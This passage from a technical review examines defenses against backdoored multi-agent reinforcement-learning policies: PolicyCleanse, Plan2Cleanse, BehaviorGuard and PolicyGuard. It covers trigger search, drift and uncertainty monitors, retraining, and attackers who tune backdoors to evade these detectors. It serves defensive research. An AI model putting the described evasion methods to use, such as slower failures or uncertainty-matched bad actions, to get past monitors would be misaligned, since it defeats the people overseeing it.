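Two detectors from 2026 are more promising because they look for unusual behavior by the agent itself. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to sequences of states and actions from clean play. The model is less certain about steps unlike those it has seen, and this uncertainty serves as a warning during play. Across seven games, the average AUROC was 0.859 for triggers made of another agent's actions and 0.856 for changes to the input. An AUROC of 0.859 means that a randomly chosen backdoored step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean step about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

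Their theory helps explain which part of the attack this method can detect. With enough clean data, the uncertainty approaches zero for any state-action pair from the same distribution as clean play, which should include an opponent's pause and the agent's normal reaction to it. This doesn't apply to the agent's failure afterward, because a clean agent in the same position would act differently. A wrestler that drops to the ground is an obvious case, but a marine that retreats from a fight may be harder to flag, since clean marines also retreat sometimes. The multi-agent games that Guo and Huang cite are the two-player MuJoCo contests, so their average doesn't show how well the method would work against BLAST.

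In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues detect backdoors using only the policy's action probabilities, which they found a backdoor shifts even in games without a trigger. Their detector scores how far these probabilities stray from their usual values in clean runs. In Breakout, policies backdoored with *TrojDRL* had more spread-out scores than clean policies, with more extreme values. In humanoid Sumo, the scores of wrestlers backdoored with *BackdooRL* were instead unusually concentrated.

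If this holds generally, a defender wouldn't need any triggered games. But BackdooRL's imitation training could make a wrestler's behavior more uniform even without a backdoor. A control wrestler trained to imitate recordings of clean matches would show how much of the difference comes from the backdoor, but *PolicyCleanse* also lacked this control.

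## Can a defender find the trigger by playing against the policy?

A defender can search for the trigger by playing against the policy, without waiting for an attacker to use it. PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues' detector for two-player games, trains an opponent to make the policy fail. If the opponent finds a few moves after which the policy collapses, the defender has a pseudo-trigger and a reason to suspect a backdoor. Plan2Cleanse, published by Chen and colleagues in May 2026, searches for such moves with a tree search instead of a trained opponent. For detection, both methods need a copy of the game and thousands of matches, but not the policy's parameters.

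### A few moves, then fifty steps of waiting

In PolicyCleanse, the policy under test, called the target, plays but doesn't learn. Each match has two phases. The searching opponent first acts for $N$ steps, which is 10 in the humanoid games and 40 in Run to Goal (Ants). It then stands idle for $M = 50$ steps while the defender adds up the target's rewards $R_T$ and reverses the sign:

$$R_{sum} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M} R_T^{(t)}$$

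A high $R_{sum}$ therefore means that the target earned little. If the sum is abnormally high, the searching opponent receives +1000, and otherwise −1000. It also gains whatever the target loses during the first $N$ steps, so its full objective is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_T^{(t)} + \gamma^N R_S^{(N)}$$

where $R_S^{(N)}$ is the +1000 or −1000. PPO adjusts the opponent's policy to raise this total. At a discount of 0.995, the final +1000 is still worth about 951 at the start of a humanoid match and 818 at the start of an ant match, so it will usually outweigh the smaller rewards along the way.

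For ants, Guo and colleagues decide what counts as abnormal by letting the target play 500 times against an idle opponent. If $m$ is the median of the 500 sums, the threshold is

$$T = m + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{median}\left(|R_{sum} - m|\right)$$

The factor 1.4826 converts the median deviation into a standard deviation if the sums follow a bell curve, so the threshold is about four standard deviations above the middle. Medians are useful here because a few extreme matches hardly change them. Suppose the target typically earns 100 points, so $m = -100$, and half of the sums lie within 10 points of $m$. The threshold is then about −41, and the opponent succeeds if the target earns fewer than 41 points. The humanoid games need no such calculation, because the defender only checks whether the humanoid has fallen.

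Using an idle opponent for the reference matches has a drawback, because standing still was BackdooRL's main trigger. An ant with that trigger would fail in many of the 500 matches, so its failures would look normal. Guo and colleagues gave each backdoored agent random trigger actions, so their tests didn't expose this problem. A defender could avoid it by using ordinary opponents for the reference matches. In the humanoid games, the idle phase would instead help the defender, because standing still would be the trigger.

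### Why the search waits and starts again

The search has to wait because a backdoored agent takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues found that the rewards of failing and ordinary policies were hard to tell apart in the first steps but clearly different after about 40. They tried waiting periods of 20 to 60 steps with 50 backdoored humanoids, and detection improved until the wait reached 50 steps. An experiment with ants led them to the same conclusion.

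An idle opponent also makes the result easier to interpret. If the opponent kept moving during the second phase, it might win by playing well or by knocking the target over. A humanoid that falls while its opponent stands still is more suspicious.

The search may also fail from some starting positions, because moves that activate the backdoor from one position may not do so from another. The game's random seed sets these positions, so PolicyCleanse keeps the seed fixed during each search to let the opponent practice from the same start. The defender then repeats the search with other seeds and classifies the target as backdoored if any search finds a pseudo-trigger.

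### Four hundred agents, no reported errors

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games: both versions of Run to Goal, You Shall Not Pass and humanoid Sumo. Across 500 starts, the search found a pseudo-trigger within 2,000 rounds of training from at least 11.6% of starts with backdoored ants and 36.6% with backdoored humanoids. It found none with clean agents. One success is enough to identify a backdoored agent, so the search classified all the agents correctly within 2,500 rounds.

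This is a strong result, but testing 50 clean agents per game can't rule out occasional false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean agents would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 50.

The absence of false alarms among ants is surprising. If the sums followed a bell curve, about one match in 32,000 would cross the threshold by chance. A search of 2,500 rounds from each of 500 starts involves at least 1.25 million matches, so each clean ant tested this way would produce about 40 false alarms. Perhaps clean ants' rewards have a natural lower limit, or matches from the same start are too similar for extreme results to occur by chance. A defender who applies the method to another game should first check its false-alarm rate on clean policies.

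The search can succeed without reproducing the attacker's trigger. Guo and colleagues planted triggers that normally lasted 25 steps, but the searching opponent could act for only 10 steps against a humanoid before standing idle. Its pseudo-triggers still lowered the target's rewards in much the same way as the real ones. The backdoored network had evidently learned to respond to a range of movements, and the search had to find only one of them.

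Longer planted triggers were easier to detect. Guo and colleagues tried lengths from 10 to 50 steps, and the share of successful starts generally rose with length. BackdooRL found that longer triggers also do more damage, so an attacker faces a trade-off between damage and stealth. Agents that stood idle or moved at random after the trigger were harder to detect than agents that failed quickly, because they lost less often.

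On an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card, 2,500 rounds took about six hours for either type of agent. The search generally found its first pseudo-trigger within 1,000 rounds, or about two and a half hours.

### Are three starts enough?

Guo and colleagues write that three starts are enough to detect every backdoor. This doesn't fit the lowest success rates they report. If each start succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ starts succeeds is

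$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

The table applies this formula to the lowest rates for ants and humanoids, and to the 80% reported for a single start in three of the four games.

| Number of starts | 11.6% per start (ants, lowest) | 36.6% per start (humanoids, lowest) | 80% per start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 36.6% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 74.5% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 70.9% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

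If a single start succeeds 80% of the time, three starts are nearly enough, so the claim agrees with the experiment behind it. But if the single-start rate is 11.6%, three starts would miss more than two-thirds of the backdoored ants. That rate would be too low to appear on the chart in Guo and colleagues' conference version, which begins at 60%. They don't explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that the lowest rates come from the agents that stood idle or moved at random, while the experiment with three starts used only fast-failing agents. Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. They rebuilt PolicyCleanse and measured a success rate of 60.9% for humanoids with up to 1,000 matches per start, compared with what they say was about 80% in the original with 3,000 matches. For ants, they measured 59.5%. At these rates, three starts would detect about 94% of humanoids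 and 93% of ants, much better than 31%.

A cautious defender would plan for the lowest rate, 11.6%, which requires 38 starts for a 99% chance of detection. If the six hours of computing cover only one start, 38 starts would take more than nine days on one graphics card, although several cards could share the work. The calculation assumes the starts are independent. If a particular backdoor is hard to set off from every starting position, further starts will help less than calculated.

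### An attacker who knows the detector

Guo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with a backdoored policy that fails more slowly. The attacker uses the detector to find out how badly the policy can fail without being caught. Returns can range from −1000 to +1000, so the attacker first trains a failing policy with a return of about 0, builds it into a backdoored agent and runs PolicyCleanse on the agent for up to 5,000 rounds. If the detector finds a pseudo-trigger, the attacker tries a milder failure, with a return of 500. If it finds nothing, the attacker tries a worse one, with a return of −500. Each step of this search halves the remaining range, so 11 steps narrow it to less than one point.

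The printed version of this procedure has an error: the attacker continues only while the range is smaller than one point, but the range starts at 2,000, so the procedure would stop before the first round. Guo and colleagues report that the attack took 10 to 13 rounds, which fits a rule of continuing while the range is larger than one point.

The slower agents escaped detection in all four games, but they did less damage and took up to 59% longer to fail. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker has little reason to use such a backdoor, which also gives people more time to notice and intervene. Their conclusion is convincing for the three games in which the trigger did little more damage than ordinary play. In Run to Goal (Humans), however, the attacker would still have a backdoor that did some damage and escaped detection.

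The experiment also didn't let the defender adapt to the attack. The detector used its standard settings, including the 50-step wait, but a defender who expected slow failures could wait longer. If a failure takes 59% longer, the equivalent wait is about 80 steps. However, many humanoid matches last only 60 to 70 steps, and a very long wait would let ordinary mistakes accumulate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might evade the detector without losing their effect.

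### What the search can miss

PolicyCleanse assumes that the backdoor causes a visible failure. The effect of a SCAB learner's four bad moves on a sum over 50 steps could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The search would also miss an agent that fails only after the observing phase. More generally, Yu and colleagues warn that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, so detectors that rely on rewards will miss some backdoors.

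The defender also needs a game in which they can choose the other agent's moves and measure the result. To test a driving policy, for example, they need a traffic simulator in which they can control another car. If the trigger depends on something the simulator leaves out, searching won't find it. In a team game, the defender must also control a unit that the backdoored member can see. Neither Guo's group nor Chen's tested its method on cooperative teams.

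Even a defender with full control of the game needs feedback on partly correct triggers to search efficiently. Suppose a trigger consists of $k$ moves, each chosen from $m$ possibilities. If the target plays slightly worse after each correct move, the defender can find the moves one at a time, in about $m \times k$ trials. If nothing changes until the whole sequence is correct, the defender may need up to $m^k$ trials. With five possible moves, a four-step trigger takes about 20 trials in the first case and up to 625 in the second. An eight-step trigger takes about 40 and up to 390,625.

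The backdoors in Guo and colleagues' tests probably gave such clues, since the agents responded to sequences that differed from the planted triggers. A backdoor written as explicit code would give fewer. Guo, who led the work on PolicyCleanse, later reported with Huang that PolicyCleanse fails completely against such hard-coded attacks, with an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Their own detector, PolicyGuard, reached 0.878 against hard-coded triggers made of another agent's actions. PolicyGuard doesn't have to find the trigger, but it can raise an alarm only once the backdoored behavior has begun, whereas a successful search exposes the backdoor before anyone uses the policy.

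The search is even harder when the trigger requires exact positions. If an enemy makes BLAST's trigger moves from slightly too far away, the policy should not respond, so the defender may not realize they have almost found the trigger. Yu and colleagues conclude that methods based on trigger patterns fail against triggers with spatial or temporal conditions.

A systematic search might still find a short trigger of this kind. Suppose one saved game state in 100 has an enemy unit in the right starting position, and the unit can make five different moves. Trying all 625 four-move sequences from 100 states takes 62,500 trials. If the defender watches the team for 30 steps after each sequence, the search needs about two million steps, which is manageable in a simulator. An eight-move trigger would require about 1.5 billion steps. The defender would also have to repeat the search for each enemy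 unit, and the backdoored agent's own movement would spoil some attempts.

The defender would also have to recognize the trigger after finding it. Clean StarCraft teams sometimes lose too, so one defeat after a particular sequence proves little. Normally the defender could repeat the sequence from slightly different positions and see whether the team keeps losing. But if the trigger requires exact positions, even a small change can prevent it from working. The defender would then have to vary something else, such as the positions of units that aren't involved in the trigger.

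### Searching with a tree

Plan2Cleanse treats finding a trigger as a planning problem and solves it with Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from one state of the match. Each branch is a possible move by the opponent and leads to the state that follows the target's reply. The program repeatedly follows a path through the tree, adds a new move at the end and plays on in the simulator to estimate how badly the target will do. It then concentrates on the moves that led to the worst results for the target.

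A humanoid's move consists of 17 continuous numbers, so the program can't list every possible move and instead samples them, using a technique based on Voronoi cells. The cell of a sampled move contains every move closer to it than to any other sampled move. With a set probability, the program samples a move from the whole range. Otherwise it samples from the cell of the best move so far.

Suppose a move is a single number between 0 and 1, and the program has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If 0.5 worked best, its cell runs from 0.35 to 0.7. The program may next try 0.6, and if that works better, the new cell runs from 0.55 to 0.75. The cells around successful moves shrink as the program tries more moves near them, while the occasional samples from the whole range keep it from overlooking a better region.

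After each trial, the program updates the estimated value of the moves that led there:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t^{(-)} + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the opponent's move and $r_t^{(-)}$ is the target's reward with the sign reversed. The maximum suits this purpose because the defender needs only one sequence that works. Suppose 20 continuations follow a move, and only one makes the target collapse, scoring 100 while the others score 0. Their average is 5, but their maximum is 100, so the program will return to that branch. The maximum also keeps high scores that occurred by chance, so Chen and colleagues replay each candidate sequence to check that it reliably causes the failure.

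They use almost the same definitions of failure as PolicyCleanse. A humanoid fails if it falls, and an ant fails if its reward is more than four scaled median deviations worse than usual. The ant's reference matches use 500 random action sequences instead of an idle opponent, which avoids the problem with a trigger that consists of standing still.

Tree search requires more from the simulator because the defender has to return to the same point in a match to try several continuations. The defender can do this by restoring a saved state or replaying the match from the beginning. If the target has a recurrent network, the defender also has to return its memory to the state it was in at that point. A defender who can reach the policy only through a remote service may not be able to save its memory and would then have to replay every match.

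### Plan2Cleanse against PolicyCleanse

Chen and colleagues used BackdooRL's method to train 10 backdoored policies for each environment, with 2,000 ordinary games and 500 poisoned ones. The environments were the two versions of Run to Goal and a simulated mobile network, in which a controller decides which base station each phone uses and how much power it gets. In the network, one malicious phone triggers the backdoor with a sequence of signal measurements. This trigger is between a behavioral trigger and a falsified input, because the phone's measurements become part of what the controller observes.

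The table shows the average share of starts from which each method found a trigger, with up to 1,000 matches per start.

| Environment | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger almost always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
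| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse did much better in four of the five settings and about equally well in the fifth. Its advantage was greatest when the trigger rarely worked. Such a backdoor is harder to find but also less useful to an attacker, who can't rely on it. Chen and colleagues also ran the full search on clean policies and found no triggers in any environment.

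Guo and colleagues didn't compare PolicyCleanse's trained opponent with random search, so their results don't show how much the training contributed. In Chen and colleagues' version of the ant game, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves, so the training seems to have contributed nothing. With humanoids, the training clearly helped, raising the success rate from 3.0% to 60.9%.

The random-search rates imply that about one random sequence in 1,100 sets off the ant's backdoor, compared with about one in 33,000 for the humanoid's.

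The limit of 1,000 matches probably favors Plan2Cleanse, because a trained opponent needs many matches before it learns anything. This may explain part of Plan2Cleanse's advantage with humanoids, since PolicyCleanse found more triggers in them with 3,000 matches. The two studies also used different agents. Chen and colleagues' version of PolicyCleanse succeeded with 59.5% of ant starts, while the original study's lowest rate was 11.6%, even with 2,000 rounds of training. Chen and colleagues' ants may have been easier to trigger, or their threshold for failure may have been easier to reach.

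Chen and colleagues report that Plan2Cleanse needs an average of 46 game steps per trigger with humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the averages are 384 and 1,296. The figure of 46 is probably the total number of steps divided by the number of triggers found, which would be low because the program can quickly produce many close variants once it has found one trigger. Finding the first trigger probably takes more steps, since 46 steps cover fewer than five 10-step sequences, and only about one random sequence in 33,000 works.

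The search found triggers that only partly resembled the planted ones. For humanoids, the average distance between a found trigger and the planted one was 2.51, compared with 3.70 between the planted trigger and ordinary movements. For ants, the distances were 1.88 and 2.38. In both games, the found triggers were further from ordinary movements than the planted trigger. The search may therefore have found exaggerated versions of the trigger, which would be enough to expose the backdoor but not to predict exactly what the attacker will do.

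Two further tests suggest that the method doesn't depend on detailed rewards. Adding random noise to the rewards hardly changed its success rate and caused no false alarms in 100,000 matches. The method also found triggers from nearly every start when the target received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which would be useful in tasks where nobody has defined a reward for every step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tree search can't try everything and may miss a rare trigger, so they recommend repeating the search from several seeds.

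### Replanning during play

Plan2Cleanse can also use the triggers it finds to protect the agent during a match. The defender stores the dangerous opponent moves, the regions around them and the states that lead up to the failure. When the opponent's move falls into one of these regions, Plan2Cleanse pauses the backdoored policy and searches for a better action.

The candidates are the policy's own action and versions of it with small random changes. The program simulates each one a few steps ahead, adding random changes to the first few actions and then letting the policy continue. It chooses the candidate with the highest total reward. In the MuJoCo games, this takes 500 short simulations, or about 2,000 simulated steps, for each action it replaces. When the opponent's moves are no longer suspicious, the policy plays normally again. Its parameters never change, unlike in PolicyCleanse,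 which retrains the policy after finding a pseudo-trigger.

The table shows the winning rates against opponents that perform the trigger.

| Defense | Humanoids | Ants |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse retraining | 39.7% | 40.3% |
| Plan2Cleanse replanning | 53.3% | 31.3% |

The humanoid's rates given earlier were 34.7% with the backdoor and no defense, and 47.0% without a backdoor, so replanning more than made up for the backdoor. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to better control of the humanoid's movements. That seems right, but replanning tests 500 options in an accurate simulator, so it would probably help a clean humanoid too. Giving the clean humanoid the same replanning would show how much of the gain comes from blocking the backdoor.

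Replanning worked less well than retraining for ants. One reason may be that the program replaces the agent's actions but doesn't erase the trigger from its memory. The recurrent network still observes the opponent's moves, and BackdooRL trains it to keep failing after the trigger ends. The policy may therefore still take losing actions if it regains control when the opponent stops behaving suspiciously. Ant matches last much longer than humanoid matches, which leaves more time for this to happen. The random changes may also be too small to turn a very bad action into a good one.

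In the mobile network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. Each replacement took about 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for much of this network control, where decisions take between 10 milliseconds and a second. A humanoid's replacement takes 40 times as many simulated steps, and the program also has to predict what the opponent will do next. In a MuJoCo match, the program can pause the game and simulate the physics exactly, but a physical robot would have to finish the same search before its next movement, using only an approximate model of its surroundings.

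## Can a backdoored policy be repaired or stopped during play?

The simplest repair is to keep training the policy on ordinary games in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this with BackdooRL. They generated 1,000 games without the trigger, trained each backdoored agent on them for 200 passes, and tested it in 1,000 games against an opponent that used the trigger. The last column of the table shows how often the agents won without the trigger before retraining.

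| Game | Wins with trigger, before | Wins with trigger, after | Wins without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (Ants) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 49.9% |
| Run to Goal (Humans) | 9.9% | 5.0% | 47.1% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 23.8% | 49.9% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 10.9% | 22.5% | 28.1% |

Retraining closed between 21% and 67% of the gap in three games but made the humanoid in Run to Goal worse, possibly because of overfitting. Another 500 passes changed the winning rates by about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues don't report how the retrained agents played without the trigger, so some of the gains may come from better play in general.

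### Why ordinary games don't erase the backdoor

Let $\rho$ be the share of training games that contain the trigger. The total training error is then

$$L = (1 - \rho)\, L_{\text{ordinary}} + \rho\, L_{\text{triggered}}$$

In ordinary games $\rho$ is close to zero, so the agent's mistakes after a trigger add almost nothing to the error, however bad they are. Its response to the trigger changes only because the network uses the same parameters for all situations, and the agent already plays ordinary games well, so there is little error to correct. Repeating the same recordings adds no triggers, so it isn't surprising that 500 more passes made no difference.

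Liu and colleagues retrained a SCAB learner in new matches against normal opponents. After 128,000 steps, it still responded to 69.5% of triggers, down from 83.2%, and triggers still cut its return from 9.4 to 3.1. The starting rate is the same as that of their PPO learner with an LSTM in Surround, where matches average more than 1,200 steps, which suggests the retraining covered only about 100 matches.

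Longer retraining might do more against SCAB, because its trigger also occurs by accident. If normal opponents pause for four steps as often as the backdoored learner did without a trigger, 128,000 steps would contain about 900 such pauses. A learner that responds to one wastes a few moves and gets no gift, so training gradually discourages the response. If the trigger required exact positions, training would have far fewer chances to correct the response.

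### Correcting the games that the agent lost

A defender who has found a pseudo-trigger can add the missing examples to the training data. In PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues take games in which a pseudo-trigger made the agent fail and replace its actions with better ones. For step $n$, the replacement is the first action of the best continuation from that point:

$$\hat{a}^{(n)} = \arg\max_{a^{(n)}} \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_T(\hat{s}^{(t)}, \hat{a}^{(t)}), \qquad \hat{s}^{(n)} = s^{(n)}$$

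The defender starts from the state $s^{(n)}$ that the backdoored agent reached in the lost game and uses reinforcement learning to search for the highest-reward continuation. If the defender has a clean agent, that agent can supply the actions instead. The backdoored agent then learns by imitation from both corrected and ordinary games.

For example, if a humanoid begins to fold its knees after a pseudo-trigger, the corrected recording pairs that posture with a movement that keeps the humanoid upright. Once it is nearly on the ground, any movement may be too late to help, so the corrections to its early movements probably matter most.

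The repair needs few corrected games. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary games for ants and 100,000 for each humanoid task. About 1,000 corrected games (9% of the training data) worked best for ants, and 1,500 (1.5%) were enough for humanoids. Adding more corrected games made the ants perform worse. The repair took about two hours per agent, not counting the search for pseudo-triggers.

With the same number of samples, this method beat Wang and colleagues' retraining by at least 3 percentage points in every game. Correcting the response to pseudo-triggers also weakened the response to the original trigger, which the opponents performed in this test. The repair is incomplete, since the retrained humanoid in the Plan2Cleanse tests won less often than a clean one.

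The method also depends on the search finding the backdoor, because otherwise the defender has no failed games to correct. Retraining requires access to the network's parameters, and it would not remove a backdoor written as separate code.

### BehaviorGuard: unusual action probabilities

BehaviorGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in May 2026, tries to stop the backdoor during play without finding the trigger. It monitors the probability $p_{t,k}$ that the policy gives to each action $k$ at step $t$. From clean games, the defender calculates each probability's average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The drift score is

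$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \left( \frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon} \right)^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with average probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. A step with probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 scores about 1.1. If a trigger changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is about 112.

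The alarm level is the 95th percentile of the scores in clean games. Because 5% of clean steps exceed this level, BehaviorGuard intervenes only while the last five steps are all above it. During that time, it replaces the policy's action with a reference action half of the time. The reference action is the most common action at the same time step in clean games, regardless of what is happening in the current match.

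The defender needs the policy's action probabilities and a set of clean games, but doesn't have to retrain the policy or measure its rewards. Yu and colleagues calibrated the method with 1,000 games when they measured its running time, but they don't make clear whether the games come from the suspect policy or a clean one. If the suspect policy plays them, its usual behavior becomes the baseline, and only its response to the trigger should stand out. If a clean policy has to play them, the defender could use that policy instead of the suspect one.

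The table shows winning rates. The competitive agents carry BackdooRL backdoors, and the teams carry MARNet's, whose trigger is a texture in the environment.

| Task | No trigger, no defense | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, no defense | Trigger, retrained | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 51.0% | 18.3% | 27.7% | 47.8% |
| Sumo (Humans) | 33.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 27.8% | 36.6% |
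| Run to Goal (Ants) | 49.9% | 49.4% | 18.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% |
| Team, QMIX | 99.1% | 98.5% | 21.9% | 82.6% | 96.9% |
| Team, COMA | 95.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 82.3% | 94.2% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost wins in both competitive and cooperative tasks, and lowered performance in ordinary play by at most 0.6 percentage points. Retraining restored fewer wins and, in the competitive games, did more harm to ordinary play. In You Shall Not Pass, the retrained agent's win rate without the trigger fell from 48.7% to 37.3%.

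For competitive games, Yu and colleagues add a measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found 92% of triggered matches in You Shall Not Pass, 88% in Sumo and 90% in Run to Goal. Without the added measure, it found only 45% to 52%. They report no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate for teams.

The detector's score combines averages over a whole match, but the defense must act on individual steps, so the 1% rate doesn't measure how often BehaviorGuard replaces actions in ordinary play. The win rates without a trigger are better evidence that it does little harm, at least against familiar opponents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents may require recalibration, which is a serious limitation in competitive games, where opponents change all the time.

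A more basic problem with the humanoid and ant results is that the drift score needs a list of actions with a probability for each, but these agents' actions are continuous. Yu and colleagues list continuous actions as future work, yet report results for these games without explaining how they calculated the score or chose the reference actions. The results are also surprising. A humanoid has to move in a way that suits its current posture, so replacing half of its movements with ones from the same moment in other matches should often make it fall. Yu and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check how it handles these games.

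### PolicyGuard: unfamiliar situations and actions

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang published in June 2026, doesn't need the policy's parameters or action probabilities, but they used 20,000 clean games to fit its model. A recurrent network summarizes the match so far, and a Gaussian process estimates how uncertain the model is about the current step. With a single reference point at distance $d$ and a simple version of the model, the uncertainty is

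$$U = 1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. A step only $0.1\ell$ away has an uncertainty of 0.01, while one $2\ell$ away has an uncertainty of 0.98. The full model uses hundreds of reference points.

The model takes complete matches as input, so Guo and Huang attach the endings of recorded games to a match in progress. They score the current step in each version and average the middle half of the scores. Accuracy stopped improving beyond about 64 recorded games.

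The PolicyGuard paper also includes a proof that backdoored steps have higher expected uncertainty than ordinary ones. The proof assumes that backdoored steps lie farther from the reference points, which is close to its conclusion. Even with that assumption, the last part of the argument doesn't hold in general. For example, if two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.90 to both has an uncertainty of about 0.15, but a step that is less similar to both, at 0.88 and 0.63, has an uncertainty below 0.10. The support for PolicyGuard therefore comes from its experiments.

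In the competitive games, PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.896 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.895 in Run to Goal with humanoids, 0.881 in Sumo and 0.766 in Run to Goal with ants. SHINE, a 2024 defense, did slightly better with ants, at 0.781, but it can't evaluate any step until the match is over. Guo and Huang didn't test cooperative tasks.

They give no false-alarm rates for the competitive games. In two Atari games with a different attack, PolicyGuard caught 75% to 80% of backdoored steps while falsely flagging about 10% of clean ones. At that rate, a 60-step humanoid match would produce about six false alarms.

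PolicyGuard only raises an alarm, so how much it reduces clean performance depends on what the defender does next. Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action or combining PolicyGuard with SHINE. A safe default isn't obvious for a humanoid in mid-stride, since stopping could make it fall.

The competitive tests also lack a control. The triggers were random movements, and once the backdoor was active, the opponent kept performing them until the end of the match. Such an opponent would be unusual even for a clean agent. PolicyGuard's score depends on both the situation and the agent's action, so the opponent's behavior, rather than the backdoor, may have caused some of the alarms. Scoring a clean agent in the same matches would show how many.

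### Is there enough time to intervene?

The fast-failing humanoids in BackdooRL lose within a few dozen steps, and the last chance to save a match may come much sooner. Guo and Huang observed that backdoored agents in these games typically need at least 10 consecutive bad steps to fail. They therefore tested PolicyGuard on the first four steps after the trigger took effect, which would leave about six steps to respond. Neither they nor Yu and colleagues report how long their defenses take to raise a first alarm.

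BehaviorGuard can't intervene before the fifth bad step. If each bad step exceeds the alarm level with probability $q$, independently of the others, the average wait for five in a row is

$$\frac{1 - q^5}{(1 - q)\, q^5}$$

This is about 7 steps at $q = 0.9$, 17 at $q = 0.7$ and 62 at $q = 0.5$, by which time most humanoids would have lost. Even after BehaviorGuard intervenes, about half of the bad actions still go through, and one normal-looking step ends the intervention.

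A defender using PolicyGuard also has to choose between speed and false alarms. In Atari, it catches 75% of bad steps and falsely flags 10% of clean ones. If its errors were independent, acting on any alarm within four steps would stop 99.6% of attacks but interrupt 34% of clean four-step stretches. Requiring alarms on at least three of the four steps would reduce the interruptions to 0.4% but stop only 74% of attacks. In practice, consecutive steps are similar, so both kinds of error would tend to cluster.

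SCAB's standard response lasts only four steps, so BehaviorGuard's five-step rule would usually miss it. A shorter window would let the defense react sooner, but Yu and colleagues found that short windows tend to cause premature corrections in Atari games. No published work tests either defense against SCAB.

### Which member of a team should the defense correct?

In a competitive game, BehaviorGuard corrects only the agent it protects. In a team, the clean members may also act strangely, as some marines did after BLAST's trigger. BehaviorGuard combines the alarms from all members so that it doesn't have to identify the backdoored one. Once the combined count reaches five, BehaviorGuard may replace any member's action.

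Yu and colleagues don't specify how to combine the counts, and the choice strongly affects when the defense intervenes. Each member can have at most five alarms in a five-step window. If the defense averages the counts, it intervenes only when every member has exceeded the alarm level at every step, so one misbehaving marine out of eight could never trigger it. If it uses the highest count, one marine can trigger it, but a false alarm for any marine can change the whole team's actions. If it adds the counts, eight clean marines produce two alarms per window on average and reach five about 5% of the time, assuming independent steps.

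The correction may also hurt clean members. A marine that should shoot the nearest enemy may instead move left because marines usually moved left at that point in earlier games. Even so, BehaviorGuard did well against an attack similar to BLAST. Yu and colleagues measure the recovery as

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{triggered}}{\text{clean} - \text{triggered}}$$

BehaviorGuard scored 0.953, compared with 0.840 for SHINE and 0.817 for BIRD. If a clean team won 96% of its matches and a triggered team won 4%, a score of 0.953 would mean that the triggered team won about 92% with the defense. Yu and colleagues don't report the actual win rates for this test or compare the result with correcting only the backdoored team member.

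A team's owner would have to find the backdoored member before replacing or retraining it. The order in which the agents trigger alarms might help, since the backdoored agent should change its behavior first and its teammates should change theirs only after observing it.

### Attackers who know about the defense

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against an attacker who could use its model. In the games Run to Goal (with humanoids) and You Shall Not Pass, the attacker created bad actions by adding noise to normal ones and adjusting it until the uncertainty matched that of ordinary play. The attacker then trained a BackdooRL agent to take these actions after a random trigger. The agent didn't learn the backdoor at poisoning rates up to 40%. At higher rates, the trigger worked better, but the agent played noticeably worse without it, and its uncertainty after the trigger rose well above normal.

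This is encouraging, but the attacker's method was fairly weak. Noisy versions of good actions are an inefficient way to lose, and imitation training may not reproduce them accurately. A stronger attacker could train the failing policy directly, rewarding it for losing and penalizing uncertainty. Guo and Huang also tested a pixel patch designed to lower the uncertainty in Breakout. After they refitted the model, PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 against the ordinary patch.

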